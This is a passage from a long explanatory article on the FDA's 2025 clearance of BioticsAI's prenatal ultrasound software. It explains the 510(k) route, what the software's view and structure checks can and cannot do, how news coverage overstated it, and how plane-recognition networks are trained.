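# BioticsAI's FDA clearance for AI prenatal ultrasound software: what was cleared and what the evidence shows

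## The mid-pregnancy scan and the FDA's route for software

On 22 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software from BioticsAI, an American start-up, for use with fetal ultrasound images. The clearance raises the question of whether the software finds abnormalities or checks that a scan is complete.

Finding abnormalities and checking that a scan is complete are both part of the anomaly scan, the ultrasound examination of fetal anatomy that most countries offer in routine prenatal care, usually at 18 to 22 weeks of pregnancy. Finding an abnormality requires a person or software to judge whether an organ such as the heart or a kidney looks as it should. The completeness check comes earlier and only establishes whether the operator captured the expected images of those organs. The FDA (2025) cleared the BioticsAI product to detect views and anatomical structures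 and to help verify the quality of the views.

### Who scans and who reads the images

An ultrasound probe sends sound waves through the mother's abdomen, and the machine turns the echoes into a moving cross-section of what lies beneath the probe. The operator tilts and slides the probe until the screen shows a standard plane, or view, which is a defined cross-section of the fetus, such as the four-chamber view of the heart. Each plane should contain certain structures. For example, the transcerebellar plane, a slice through the back of the head, should show the cerebellum and the cisterna magna, a fluid-filled space behind it. When the picture is good enough, the operator freezes and stores it, takes any measurements made on that plane, and looks for the next one, though the fetus may have turned away by then.

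In the United States, a sonographer trained to operate the equipment usually does the scanning, and a physician interprets the result. How much of the scan the physician sees live varies. *Developing an optimal maternal-fetal medicine ultrasound practice* (Stone, Bromley and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people attending a workshop of the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, the American society for specialists in high-risk pregnancy. Only 12% said that their physicians were expected to rescan every patient themselves. Half said that rescanning was at the physician's discretion, and 16% said that it rarely happened. About six in ten read more than 30 ultrasound examinations in an eight-hour day, and roughly seven in ten read at least some of them remotely. Fewer than half of the 283 people who received the survey answered it, and most of those who did worked in academic centres, so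 the figures are at best a rough guide to American practice. Stored images matter because a physician who reads remotely or does not rescan depends on what the sonographer saved, and cannot recover a missing view once the patient has gone home.

Britain divides the work differently. *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2025) recruited sonographers from radiography, midwifery, nursing and medicine, all of whom regularly performed anomaly scans independently. The national screening programme offers the scan between 18 weeks and 20 weeks and 6 days to look for 11 specific conditions.

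### The ISUOG and AIUM guidelines

BioticsAI took its lists of expected views and structures from the guidelines of two professional bodies: the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG) and, in the United States, the American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine (AIUM).

ISUOG (2022) recommends offering every pregnant woman a mid-pregnancy scan, between about 18 and 24 weeks, and sets out the minimum it should cover. This includes the number and size of the fetuses, the position of the placenta and the amount of amniotic fluid, as well as a check for malformations from head to foot. ISUOG recommends viewing the brain in three parallel slices, the transventricular, transthalamic and transcerebellar planes. For the heart, it recommends the four-chamber view, views of the two outflow tracts (the vessels through which blood leaves the heart), and a view higher in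 the chest that shows the great vessels side by side. The views beyond the four-chamber view are needed because some serious defects, such as transposition of the great arteries, affect the vessels and can leave the four chambers looking normal.

AIUM shares its standard, a practice parameter for standard ultrasound in pregnancy, with four other American bodies. The American College of Radiology publishes the joint text, which the five bodies revised in 2023; *Practice Parameters*, AIUM's index of its standards, dates AIUM's own edition to 2024. The American list overlaps heavily with ISUOG's, with small differences. The facial profile with the nasal bone and the number of vessels in the umbilical cord are minimum elements in the United States but optional for ISUOG. ISUOG includes a three-vessel view of the heart in its minimum, while the American bodies ask for the three-vessel views "if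 technically feasible".

The difference in wording between the two standards matters more for software. ISUOG phrases most entries as judgements: the cerebellum "normal in appearance", the upper lip intact, the stomach in its normal position on the left. The American list mostly names the structures, and the judgement belongs in the official interpretation that must go into the patient's record. Under either standard, a complete examination means that somebody has seen each structure and decided that it looks normal. Software that recognises a cerebellum in an image has done only the first of these.

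Checking that the examination is complete has clinical value in itself. When an operator cannot complete the examination, ISUOG recommends repeating it or sending the woman to another examiner, because an abnormality is eventually found in 0.5 to 5% of such cases. The American bodies want the report to describe any technical limitation and suggest that a follow-up scan may help. A reliable completeness check could prompt the operator to look again during the same appointment. This helps only if the operator then obtains the missing view and reads it correctly.

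Neither standard guarantees that a complete scan will detect every anomaly. ISUOG warns that detection varies significantly between centres and between operators, and that even the best operators using the best equipment will miss some anomalies, while others become visible only later in pregnancy.

### How much routine scanning finds

Three measures describe how well any such test performs, and a hypothetical example can illustrate them. Suppose a test screens 10,000 fetuses, 200 of which have an anomaly. It detects half of the 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 without one.

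Sensitivity is the share of affected cases that the test reports as affected: 100 of 200, or 50%. Specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it reports as unaffected. The test wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 healthy fetuses and correctly passes 9,702, so its specificity is 99%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. The test has flagged 198 fetuses in all, and 100 of them have an anomaly, which gives

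100 / (100 + 98) ≈ 51%.

So although the test is right about 99% of healthy fetuses, almost half of its alarms are false. Healthy fetuses outnumber affected ones by 49 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces many false alarms. If the same test looks for a rarer condition, one that affects 20 of the 10,000 fetuses, it finds 10 and wrongly flags about 100. Its positive predictive value drops to 9%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The Brazilian cohort study *Fetal structural anomalies diagnosed during the first, second and third trimesters* gives the same explanation for the low positive predictive value it found for ultrasound. A normal result can also be wrong. In the first example, 9,802 fetuses get a normal result, and 100 of them have an anomaly that the test missed.

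The largest body of evidence on real scans is *Accuracy of a first- and second-trimester ultrasound scan for identifying fetal anomalies*, a 2024 systematic review from Cochrane, an international organisation that compiles such reviews of medical research. The reviewers pooled 87 studies covering 7,057,859 fetuses in pregnancies that were low-risk or not selected by risk, and counted an anomaly as real if doctors confirmed it at birth or post-mortem.

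| | One scan at 11–14 weeks | One scan at 18–24 weeks | Both scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, any structural anomaly | 37.5% | 50.5% | 83.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 31.1–44.3% | 38.5–62.4% | 74.7–90.1% |
| Sensitivity, abdominal wall | 95.6% | 90.8% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity, digestive tract | 8.3% | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| False positives per 100,000 fetuses | 79 | 205 | 118 |

"Any structural anomaly", in the top row, covers everything from conditions that no baby survives to ones that some doctors would call normal variants. The early scan finds 37.5% of all these anomalies but 91.3% of the lethal ones. Detection depends just as much on the organ. In a typical abdominal wall defect, the bowel lies outside the body, and a view of the place where the umbilical cord enters the abdomen will show it. A blockage of the gut often shows only through its effects, such as a stomach that never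 fills or a swollen loop of bowel, and these may not have developed by 20 weeks. The average detection rate over all organs therefore depends on which anomalies the investigators chose to count.

The 50.5% figure for a single mid-pregnancy scan has become the popular one. Iraola Iribarren opened a report on the BioticsAI clearance, *AI-powered ultrasounds get medical approval. Here's how they may revolutionise prenatal screenings*, by stating that scans miss up to half of fetal abnormalities. The figure is also the least certain of the three. Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence behind it as very low certainty, and they suspect that it understates how many abnormalities the scan can detect. Women generally entered those studies after the first trimester, when other tests might already have found the obvious anomalies, leaving the subtle ones to be counted.

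The gap between 50.5% and 83.8% does not measure what an early scan adds, because no study compared the two policies directly. If the early scan finds 37.5% of anomalies and the later scan finds half of the rest, the two together should find about 69%, but the pooled result is 84%. Something other than the number of scans must differ between the two sets of studies. One possible explanation is the setting, because much of the evidence on early and two-stage scanning comes from single specialist centres, where detection may well be better than elsewhere.

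Other sources report somewhat higher detection rates for the mid-pregnancy scan. *Early Detection of Major Fetal Structural Anomalies in the First Trimester* gives 60 to 70% for major anomalies, a narrower category than Cochrane's. For heart defects, the British rate is close to the commonly quoted half. Day and colleagues cite a figure of 50.4% for infants needing heart surgery whose defect was known before birth, with wide variation between regions. Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) describes a study of more than a million pregnancies in England in which hospital trusts with more advanced first-trimester protocols found more anomalies early, up to 40.4% in one group. Together, these figures suggest that routine mid-pregnancy scanning misses roughly a third to a half of structural anomalies, and that the share depends heavily on the organ and the hospital.

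False alarms, by contrast, are rare. On Cochrane's figures, a single mid-pregnancy scan yields 896 correct diagnoses and 205 wrong ones per 100,000 fetuses, a positive predictive value of about 81%. Clinicians wrongly flag only 0.2% of healthy fetuses. Software with an advertised specificity of 99%, like the imaginary test above, would wrongly flag 1%, raising about five times as many false alarms.

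### The 510(k) route

The FDA sorts medical devices, including software that analyses medical images, into three classes by risk. BioticsAI's product is in class II, the middle class, where the usual route to market is a 510(k), named after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires it. The manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. Congress created this framework in the Medical Device Amendments of 28 May 1976.

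The manufacturer first names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, to which it will compare its own. BioticsAI named Sonio Detect, Sonio's software, which also recognises views and structures in fetal ultrasound images. Sonio Detect had also come to market through a 510(k). Predicates can form long chains, with each device compared to the one before it, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA 510(k) Explained* (2025) identifies these chains as one of the central issues in the debate over the route's safety.

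The manufacturer then has to show substantial equivalence. According to rapath's *Substantial Equivalence Explained*, the statute requires the new device to have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, with data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. BioticsAI's differences were modest. Its software connects to the clinic's network differently and works only with GE ultrasound machines, while Sonio Detect also supports machines from Samsung, Canon and Philips.

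The evidence required depends on the device. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* refers to scientific, non-clinical and clinical data "as appropriate", and notes that the content of submissions varies greatly. For image-recognition software, developers normally submit mainly engineering documentation (risk analysis, software verification, cybersecurity testing) and a standalone test, in which they run the software on stored images and compare its output with expert labels. BioticsAI submitted this kind of evidence, along with simulated-use testing. The public summary of its submission lists no reader study, in which clinicians read the same images with and without the software, and no trial in patients.

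FDA staff check that the file is complete, review it, ask for more information if they need it, and decide whether the device is substantially equivalent. If they decide it is, the manufacturer may sell it for the cleared indications for use, which state what the device does, which patients it is for and who may use it. After clearance, the manufacturer must register and list the device, label it truthfully, run a quality system and report adverse events.

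The FDA compared BioticsAI's software with Sonio Detect, which recognises views and structures, so it had to ask whether the new software does this about as safely and effectively. Reviewers did not have to consider whether clinics that use either product find more malformations. If BioticsAI had claimed that its software flags suspected malformations, the FDA would probably have counted that as a different intended use, and the company would then have needed a different predicate or a different route.

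### De Novo classification, premarket approval and the word "cleared"

One such route is De Novo classification, for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. The applicant has to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without relying on an older product. If the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones, as MedDeviceGuide points out, so competitors can follow by the less demanding 510(k) route.

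Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and the FDA reserves it for class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually through clinical studies. The FDA maintains that safety and effectiveness also underlie every 510(k) decision. That is a fair point, but in a 510(k) the FDA assesses them by comparing the device with another one.

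The FDA "approves" a device after premarket approval, "grants" a De Novo request and "clears" a device through a 510(k). The phrase "medical approval" in Iraola Iribarren's headline blurs this distinction, and a manufacturer that did the same could get into trouble. The FDA's clearance letter to BioticsAI cites a regulation on misbranding by reference to premarket notification, which bars companies from suggesting that a 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval.

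### What changed in 2026

After the BioticsAI clearance, the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper on 18 August 2026 about devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes to rate a device on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business federation, supported the idea and asked for refinements.

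The work was still under way in October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, and RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes American and British regulators discussing unfinished frameworks for generative AI. It is doubtful how far any of this would apply to BioticsAI's product, whose cleared functions sort and label images and do not generate new content.

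In February 2026 the FDA replaced the quality-system rules cited in BioticsAI's letter with the Quality Management System Regulation, which brings American requirements for design and manufacturing closer to the international standard. The new regulation applies to device makers generally, whether or not they use AI, and does not change the test for substantial equivalence.

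## What the FDA cleared and what was reported

### The company and its application

BioticsAI is a Californian start-up whose software helps clinics review prenatal ultrasound images and write the reports. Its co-founder and chief executive, Robhy Bustami, is an AI engineer from a family of obstetricians. In a 2024 interview for Cure's *Spotlight On*, Bustami said the core problem was that half of all patients with a fetal malformation are misdiagnosed. Cure had already made BioticsAI a finalist in one of its competitions. If "misdiagnosed" means "missed", Bustami's figure agrees with Cochrane's for a single mid-pregnancy scan, though Cochrane's reviewers had very little confidence in their figure.

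The FDA received BioticsAI's application on 31 March 2025 and cleared the software 266 days later, on 22 December, according to the FDA database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). News reports followed in January 2026. The clearance letter lists the date of receipt as 26 November 2025, which is probably when the last revised filing arrived. The receipt dates for Sonio Detect, the predicate, differ in the same way, with February 2023 in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2023) and June in the clearance letter. Sonio waited 165 days for that clearance and 77 for its second. These totals include any time an applicant spends answering reviewers' questions, so BioticsAI's longer wait is weak evidence that the FDA had doubts about the software.

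The FDA published its letter with a summary of the application. Applicants write these summaries, so the descriptions of the software are the company's own.

### The indications for use and their limits

The indications for use cover analysing fetal ultrasound images to detect views, to detect anatomical structures within them and to "facilitate quality criteria verification and characteristics of the views". According to BioticsAI's summary, "quality" here refers to whether the expected structures are present in the image. The software is also indicated as a concurrent reading aid, which means that healthcare professionals see its output while they examine the images, during the scan or afterwards.

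The FDA cleared the software for prescription use only, so BioticsAI cannot sell it over the counter. It is intended for trained sonographers, obstetricians, specialists in high-risk pregnancy and fetal surgeons working in a professional ultrasound setting.

The other limits in the summary follow from the images BioticsAI used to test the software. All of them came from GE machines, patients aged 18 to 44 and pregnancies of 18 to 39 weeks. The company therefore restricts the software to GE equipment and rules out its use in younger or older patients, or before 18 weeks. BioticsAI did not test it on scans of 45-year-olds, for example, though there is no evidence that it would do worse on them.

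The lower bound on gestational age limits what the software could achieve more than the other restrictions do. Iraola Iribarren presented the news of the clearance alongside Cochrane's finding that an early and a mid-pregnancy scan together detect 84% of anomalies. The early scan takes place at 11 to 14 weeks, so the software could help only with the later one. Because the software is also restricted to GE machines, a clinic with machines from several makers could use it for only some of its patients.

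### Changing the software after clearance

Developers often want to retrain a model on new images after it goes on sale. The FDA can permit this in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new 510(k). The FDA did not authorise a plan for BioticsAI, and its database does not show whether the company asked for one.

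Without a plan, BioticsAI has to judge each change as it comes. It needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or alters the intended use in a major way. In the clearance letter, the FDA refers the company to two guidance documents on how to decide, one specifically about software. If the company concludes a change is minor, it must still review, approve and document it, but it keeps the record in its own files. A clinic could then be using a model that differs somewhat from the one BioticsAI tested for the FDA, with no public record of the difference.

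Sonio's history suggests which changes lead to a new application. The second version of Sonio Detect added support for Philips machines and could also report the position of the placenta and the sex of the fetus. The third, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 16 March 2026, draws boxes around views and structures and recognises 40 views in the second and third trimesters, up from 18. None of the three versions had a change control plan. Based on this pattern, BioticsAI would probably need a new clearance to support another manufacturer's machines or to cover scans before 18 weeks. Digital Watch's *FDA clears AI software for fetal ultrasound* reported that the company is developing further features for fetal medicine and reproductive health, which the December 2025 decision does not automatically cover.

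### Sonio Detect and the devices before it

In its summary, BioticsAI accurately calls its indications "nearly identical" to Sonio Detect's, but names only the differences in network connection and supported machines. The summary of Sonio Detect's second version, which the FDA (2024) cleared on 26 April 2024, shows several other differences.

Sonio Detect covers pregnancies from 11 to 37 weeks, including the early scan. It identifies 18 views in the second and third trimesters, while BioticsAI's software identifies 13. BioticsAI's software doesn't identify the views of the heart's two outflow tracts separately. It recognises them only as part of a group of heart views, although it does look for the outflow tracts as structures. Sonio Detect also recognises the view of the placenta, which BioticsAI's lists omit even though ISUOG includes the placenta's position in a minimum scan. Sonio says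 its software verifies the quality criteria automatically, while BioticsAI describes an interface that lets the operator verify them.

Nearly all of these differences make the newer product narrower than its predicate or leave more to the user. This may be why they did not prevent clearance, since a device that does less than its predicate seldom raises new safety questions.

Sonio Detect had its own predicates. Innolitics, the Texas consultancy that handled BioticsAI's application, keeps an online library of FDA clearance documents. Two of its entries, *Sonio Detect* and *Voluson SWIFT, Voluson SWIFT+*, let readers trace the chain of predicates back to an ordinary ultrasound machine.

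| Device | Cleared | Predicate | Main novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Voluson SWIFT | October 2020 | GE Voluson P series, an ultrasound machine | SonoLyst, a feature that recognises images |
| Sonio Detect, first version | July 2023 | SonoLyst in the Voluson SWIFT | Separate cloud software for three makes of machine |
| Sonio Detect, second version | April 2024 | Sonio Detect, first version | Philips machines; placental position and fetal sex |
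| BioticsAI | December 2025 | Sonio Detect, second version | Different network connection; GE machines only |

Automatic view recognition entered the chain as a new feature of a general-purpose ultrasound machine. When the operator froze an image, SonoLyst analysed it and selected the matching item on the machine's checklist. GE's summary covers topics such as acoustic output, cleaning and electrical safety, but gives no figures for how often SonoLyst selected the right item. Sonio and BioticsAI published accuracy figures from tests on stored images. None of the four summaries reports a clinical study.

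The central function has changed little since 2020, so there is less reason for the usual worry that small differences add up over a long chain until the newest device has little in common with the oldest. A more serious weakness is that each applicant could rely on a predecessor that had never been required to show a benefit to patients. In the FDA's defence, these companies claimed only that their software labels images correctly, and comparing its labels with experts' labels tests that claim directly.

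### Product codes

The FDA gives every type of device a three-letter product code, which it links to a regulation. BioticsAI's software has the same three codes as Sonio Detect. IYN is for pulsed Doppler ultrasound systems, IYO is for pulsed echo ultrasound systems, and QIH is for software that manages and processes medical images. The software does not produce ultrasound itself, but it has the first two codes because it counts as an accessory to machines that do.

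Software that flags abnormal findings falls under another code, POK, which the FDA's *Product Classification* defines as software that helps users characterise lesions on medical images. The code's official title still refers to "lesions suspicious for cancer", but the FDA has also used it for fetal malformations. The clearest example comes from the maker of BioticsAI's predicate.

On 21 February 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Sonio Suspect, a separate product whose indications include "automatically identifying and characterizing abnormal fetal ultrasound findings". It looks for eight such findings, such as wrongly positioned great vessels or a missing corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. For each, it reports that the finding is suspected, is not suspected or cannot be analysed.

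Sonio chose Koios DS, which assesses breast lesions and thyroid nodules, as the predicate. It listed its own Sonio Detect only as a reference device, although that product was already cleared and recognised the views on which most of these findings appear. The POK regulation also required more evidence, so Sonio had to run a reader study as well as a standalone test.

BrightHeart, another company in the field, divides its products the same way. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears BrightHeart's AI ultrasound tool*, its B-Right Screen software flags signs of congenital heart disease, and a separately cleared product, B-Right Views, confirms that the operator has captured the recommended heart views. BioticsAI's December 2025 clearance is the same kind as the one for B-Right Views.

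### Does it detect malformations?

Iraola Iribarren wrote that the software can detect any anomalies and flag potential problems "such as heart or limb defects". Digital Watch described it as software that detects fetal abnormalities. The cleared indications do not support either description. BioticsAI lists body regions, standard planes and structures as the software's outputs. It mentions abnormalities in its summary only when describing some of the fetuses in the test.

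Limb defects are a particularly poor example. The software labels an image "limbs" if it finds at least one of ten elements, including the femur, foot and hand. If a fetus lacked a hand, an image of its forearm would still get the label. The femur is the only limb part with its own plane on BioticsAI's list.

BioticsAI's software could indirectly help reveal a malformation. The structures it looks for include the cavum septum pellucidum, a small fluid-filled space near the front of the brain whose absence can be a sign of abnormal brain development. When Sonio Detect cannot find this space, it marks it as unverified, while Sonio Suspect reports its absence as a suspected abnormal finding. BioticsAI's software works like Sonio Detect. It does not distinguish between a space that is absent in the fetus, an image taken at the wrong angle and a software error. A clinician who looks again may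 find a real malformation, but the diagnosis is made by the clinician and not the software.

This indirect method does not work for malformations in which every structure is present. In transposition of the great arteries, the aorta and the pulmonary artery are both present but arise from the wrong chambers of the heart. Software that checks only whether the two vessels are visible may find both and raise no alert.

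### Does it work in real time?

Iraola Iribarren also reported that the software analyses images in real time. BioticsAI's summary is inconsistent on this. Its product description refers to helping professionals perform their examinations "in real-time", but its table comparing the software with Sonio Detect has "No" for both products in the row headed "Real Time?". The description's wording probably comes from Sonio's 2024 summary, which contains almost the same sentence but has no such row in its own comparison table.

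The two statements are compatible if "real time" means something different in each. The professional submits still images, or single frames from a recorded clip, to the software over the clinic's network. The professional can do this while the patient is still on the table, so the results can arrive in time to affect the scan. The software does not analyze live video as the operator moves the probe, which is what many readers would take "real-time analysis" to mean. BioticsAI's summary gives no processing time, so it cannot confirm the report that analysis is instant.

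### Does it suggest adjustments to the image?

According to the same article, the software checks image quality and suggests adjustments for a clearer view, but BioticsAI lists no such function. The software can report that it has not found the cisterna magna in a transcerebellar image, and an experienced sonographer will often know from this how to tilt the probe. It does not give directions for moving the probe or changing settings. Unlike the first version of Sonio Detect, it also does not check whether the head fills enough of a brain image.

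Other parts of the coverage match the FDA's documents well. As both articles reported, the software flags expected views and structures that it cannot find. It also fills in a report template with the planes and structures it has identified, once the user has reviewed and confirmed the results. The developers' figure of eight minutes saved per patient refers to this paperwork, and the summary contains no timing data to check it against.

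### The case for a completeness check

The company can reasonably argue that such a tool would help clinicians find more defects, even though it detects none itself. Nobody can recognise a heart defect in a view that the operator never captured. Operators vary in skill, and a busy one may overlook a missing view in a long protocol, especially if the fetus moved at the wrong moment. A prompt during the appointment would matter most where the physician reads the images remotely. Digital Watch reported that BioticsAI had focused on consistent performance across diverse patient groups, and that Bustami stressed reliability for high-risk patients. If incomplete scans are more common in clinics with fewer specialists, those clinics would also benefit most.

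The size of the gain would depend on why clinicians miss anomalies. If the main reason is missing views, a good completeness check could raise detection considerably. It would help little if clinicians usually have the right view but overlook the defect, or if the defect has not yet developed by 20 weeks.

### "Approval" and the rule on misbranding

Digital Watch used "clears" in its headline and "FDA approval" in its text. The difference matters in American law because a finding of substantial equivalence is not an official approval. Under 21 CFR 807.97, which the FDA cites in its letter to BioticsAI, giving the impression that it is an approval is misbranding, which federal law prohibits.

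The sentence with this citation is standard in FDA clearance letters, including those to Sonio and GE, so it does not mean that the FDA suspected BioticsAI of anything. The news reports do not show a breach either. Both outlets used the word "approval" themselves, without attributing it to the company.

The regulation concerns only a device's regulatory status, so it does not address all the errors in the coverage. A company could comply by writing "FDA-cleared" and still overstate what the software does. Other requirements govern such overstatement. In its letter, the FDA reminds BioticsAI that its labelling must be truthful and not misleading, and the clearance applies only to the stated indications. To market the software as a detector of malformations, BioticsAI would need a further clearance, probably under POK and with a reader study like Sonio's.

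## How the software checks a scan

### From the ultrasound machine to the report

BioticsAI's software works on the still images and clips that the operator keeps and submits, during or after the examination. The GE machine sends them in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to a connecting program called the DICOM Adapter. BioticsAI's cloud service analyses the files, and the clinician sees the results in a web browser.

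The software shows its results in three colours, which the FDA summary defines. Green means the software has detected the expected view or structure. Red means it should be able to detect the view or structure but has not. Yellow means the product does not yet support that item, so a person has to check it. The summary mentions no colour for borderline cases, so a cerebellum that the model recognised with near certainty and one it only just recognised would presumably both appear in green.

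The clinician can overrule any of these results by moving or removing an image that the software has put under the wrong plane or body region, or by switching a structure between "found" and "not found". Clicking "Confirm Screening Results" then fills in a report template with the planes and structures. The clinic can export the report to its image archive as a structured file, which other hospital software can read entry by entry. Clinicians can also use the product without the AI, viewing the images and writing the report themselves.

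Once the clinician presses that button, the software's labels can become part of the medical record. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, advises treating every automated measurement as preliminary, because a wrong number in a report looks as plausible as a right one. BioticsAI's software supplies labels rather than measurements, but a wrong "found" label in a completed template looks just as plausible. In the British PROMETHEUS trial, Day and colleagues built the review into their tool. After the scan, the sonographer saw a candidate image for each of 13 planes and either accepted it or picked one of eight alternatives. The FDA summary does not specify whether BioticsAI's users must review each image individually before they confirm.

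### AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3

BioticsAI describes three AI components. AI-1 names the region of the body, AI-2 finds an image for each plane, and AI-3 identifies structures. The table shows what they cover.

| Part of the body | Region label from AI-1 | Planes that AI-2 names | Examples of structures that AI-3 identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | Transventricular, transthalamic, transcerebellar | Cerebellum, cisterna magna, thalami |
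| Face | Yes | Upper lip, nose and nostrils; profile; orbits and lenses | Upper lip, chin, nasal bone |
| Chest | Yes | Four-chamber view of the heart | Ventricles, aorta, pulmonary artery |
| Abdomen | Yes | Stomach and umbilical vein; cord insertion; kidneys; bladder | Stomach, kidney, bladder |
| Limbs | Yes | Femur | Femur |
| Spine | No | Lengthwise (sagittal) spine | Skin over the spine |

AI-1 is a multi-label classifier, so one image can receive more than one label. For most regions, an image gets the label if it shows any plane on a list. The "head" label, for example, covers the three brain planes, and the "chest" label covers five heart views: the four-chamber view, the two outflow tracts, the three-vessel view, and the three-vessel and trachea view. AI-2 labels only the four-chamber view individually, so the user sees the other four identified only as "chest".

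For each of its 13 planes, AI-2 outputs the submitted image with the highest confidence score. For example, if an operator saves three images of the back of the head and the model scores them 0.92, 0.64 and 0.31 for the transcerebellar plane, AI-2 outputs the first. The score reflects how closely the image resembles the transcerebellar images in the training set. It does not measure whether the cerebellum is normal, and a specialist might prefer the second image for a measurement.

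If the operator saved no transcerebellar image, some other image would still have the highest score, so the software needs a cut-off below which it shows the plane in red. The FDA summary mentions "device operating points", which are probably these cut-offs, but gives no values. If the cut-off were too high, the software would mark some captured planes red, which would waste a little of the operator's time. A cut-off that is too low is worse for a completeness check, because the software could accept a similar image as the missing plane and mark it green, and nobody would have a reason to look again.

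An AI model can give a very high score to an image that only resembles the correct view. *Anatomy-Guided Foundation Model Adaptation with Within-Case Prototype Supervision for Standard Plane Detection* (2026) describes two scans in which the frame a competing model scored highest resembled the abdominal plane in texture and probe angle but contained no section through the abdomen. Both were blind sweeps, in which the operator moves the probe along a set path without searching for particular views. A sonographer's saved images should contain far fewer of these lookalikes.

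AI-3 covers 47 structures. It labels them using what BioticsAI calls a segmentation head, the part of a network that marks which pixels belong to which structure. Filters then remove labels for structures that don't belong in the plane. For instance, if the network marks a cisterna magna in an image of the abdomen, the filter deletes that label.

This is a sensible safeguard, but it presumably depends on the software having identified the plane correctly. If the software mistook a transcerebellar image for a transthalamic one, the filter could delete the cerebellum and the cisterna magna, and both might appear in red even though they are clearly visible. The summary is also inconsistent about the cavum septum pellucidum. The product description says the software finds it in the transcerebellar plane, but the list of structures assigns it only to the other two brain planes.

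### What BioticsAI has not disclosed

The FDA summary describes the method as "Artificial Intelligence (Computer Vision)" and gives few other details. It does not disclose the architecture of BioticsAI's network or the size of its training set. Iraola Iribarren wrote that the software uses "patterns extracted from global data", but the summary does not state where the training images came from or who labelled them. The term "segmentation head" suggests that one network performs several tasks, with separate output layers on top of shared ones, but this is a guess from the wording. Published models show how developers usually build such software, though BioticsAI's may differ.

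### How a network learns to recognise a plane

A computer stores an ultrasound image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional neural network slides small filters over this grid. Filters in the first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and bright lines, and later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as the oval of a skull. The last layer produces a score for each plane. The training process, rather than a person, sets the numbers in each filter, adjusting them until the scores are accurate.

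In *SonoNet*, Baumgartner, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2016) trained an early network of this kind to recognise 13 views from the mid-pregnancy scan. They had 2,694 examinations by 45 sonographers, who had typed the names of the views onto many of the images during routine work. These captions spared the researchers most of the labelling, but the network could have learned to identify the views from them, so the researchers erased the text before training. They also added more than 100,000 background frames, because the probe is moving between views for most of an examination.

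The network turns its scores into confidences with a formula called softmax. If a_k is the score for plane k, then

confidence in plane k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j),

where the sum runs over all the planes and the background class. The confidences always add up to 1, so a gain for one plane is a loss for the others. During training, the computer compares the result with the correct label and calculates a penalty, or loss:

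loss = −ln(confidence in the correct plane).

The loss is 0.36 if the network gives the correct plane a confidence of 0.7, and 2.30 if it gives that plane 0.1. The computer then works out how each number in the filters contributed to the loss and changes that number slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over many batches of images. During training, Baumgartner and colleagues flipped the images, rotated them by up to 25 degrees and rescaled them, which made the network less likely to fit only the training images and better able to handle structures of different sizes.

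Softmax suits a task where each image shows exactly one plane. A multi-label classifier such as AI-1 normally scores each label independently from 0 to 1, so "head" and "face" can both have high scores for the same image.

Baumgartner and colleagues found the standard views in a recorded examination by tracking the network's confidence in each view throughout the video and selecting the frame where it was highest. AI-2 applies the same rule to a smaller set of images. Baumgartner's network had the most trouble with the heart. It often confused the right outflow tract with the three-vessel view, which looks very similar and differs only by a slight tilt of the probe. This may be why BioticsAI reports the outflow and vessel views only as a group, although the company gives no reason.

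Many researchers now start from a foundation model, a network that has already learned general features from a very large collection of images. *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification* (Barrientos, Du and Dvornek, 2026) compared four such models. One, USFM, had learned by reconstructing masked parts of about 2.2 million ultrasound images. Another, FetalCLIP, had learned by matching about 208,000 fetal images with their captions. The researchers added a small classification layer to each model. Using 7,129 labelled images from Spain, they trained only that layer in one version of the experiment and retrained the whole network in the other.

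FetalCLIP ranked first when only the new layer was trained, but it did much worse when the whole model was retrained. USFM ranked first with full retraining, closely followed by ResNet50, an older convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The training procedure mattered as much as the choice of model, so even if BioticsAI named its architecture, outsiders could not tell from the name how well the software works. The benchmark was also fairly easy because it had only six categories, one of which covered the whole brain. This makes it closer to AI-1's task than to AI-2's, which is to distinguish three neighbouring slices of the brain.

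Other developers combine several models. *FetalAgents* (2026) describes a system that uses four classifiers, including FetalCLIP, to recognise the standard views and three separate brain planes. Plane recognition has also moved closer to structure recognition, and according to *Structure-Augmented Standard Plane Detection with Temporal Aggregation in Blind-Sweep Fetal Ultrasound* (2026), existing methods mainly learn the two together. This makes sense because a sonographer identifies the transcerebellar plane by seeing the cerebellum.

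### How a network learns to outline a structure

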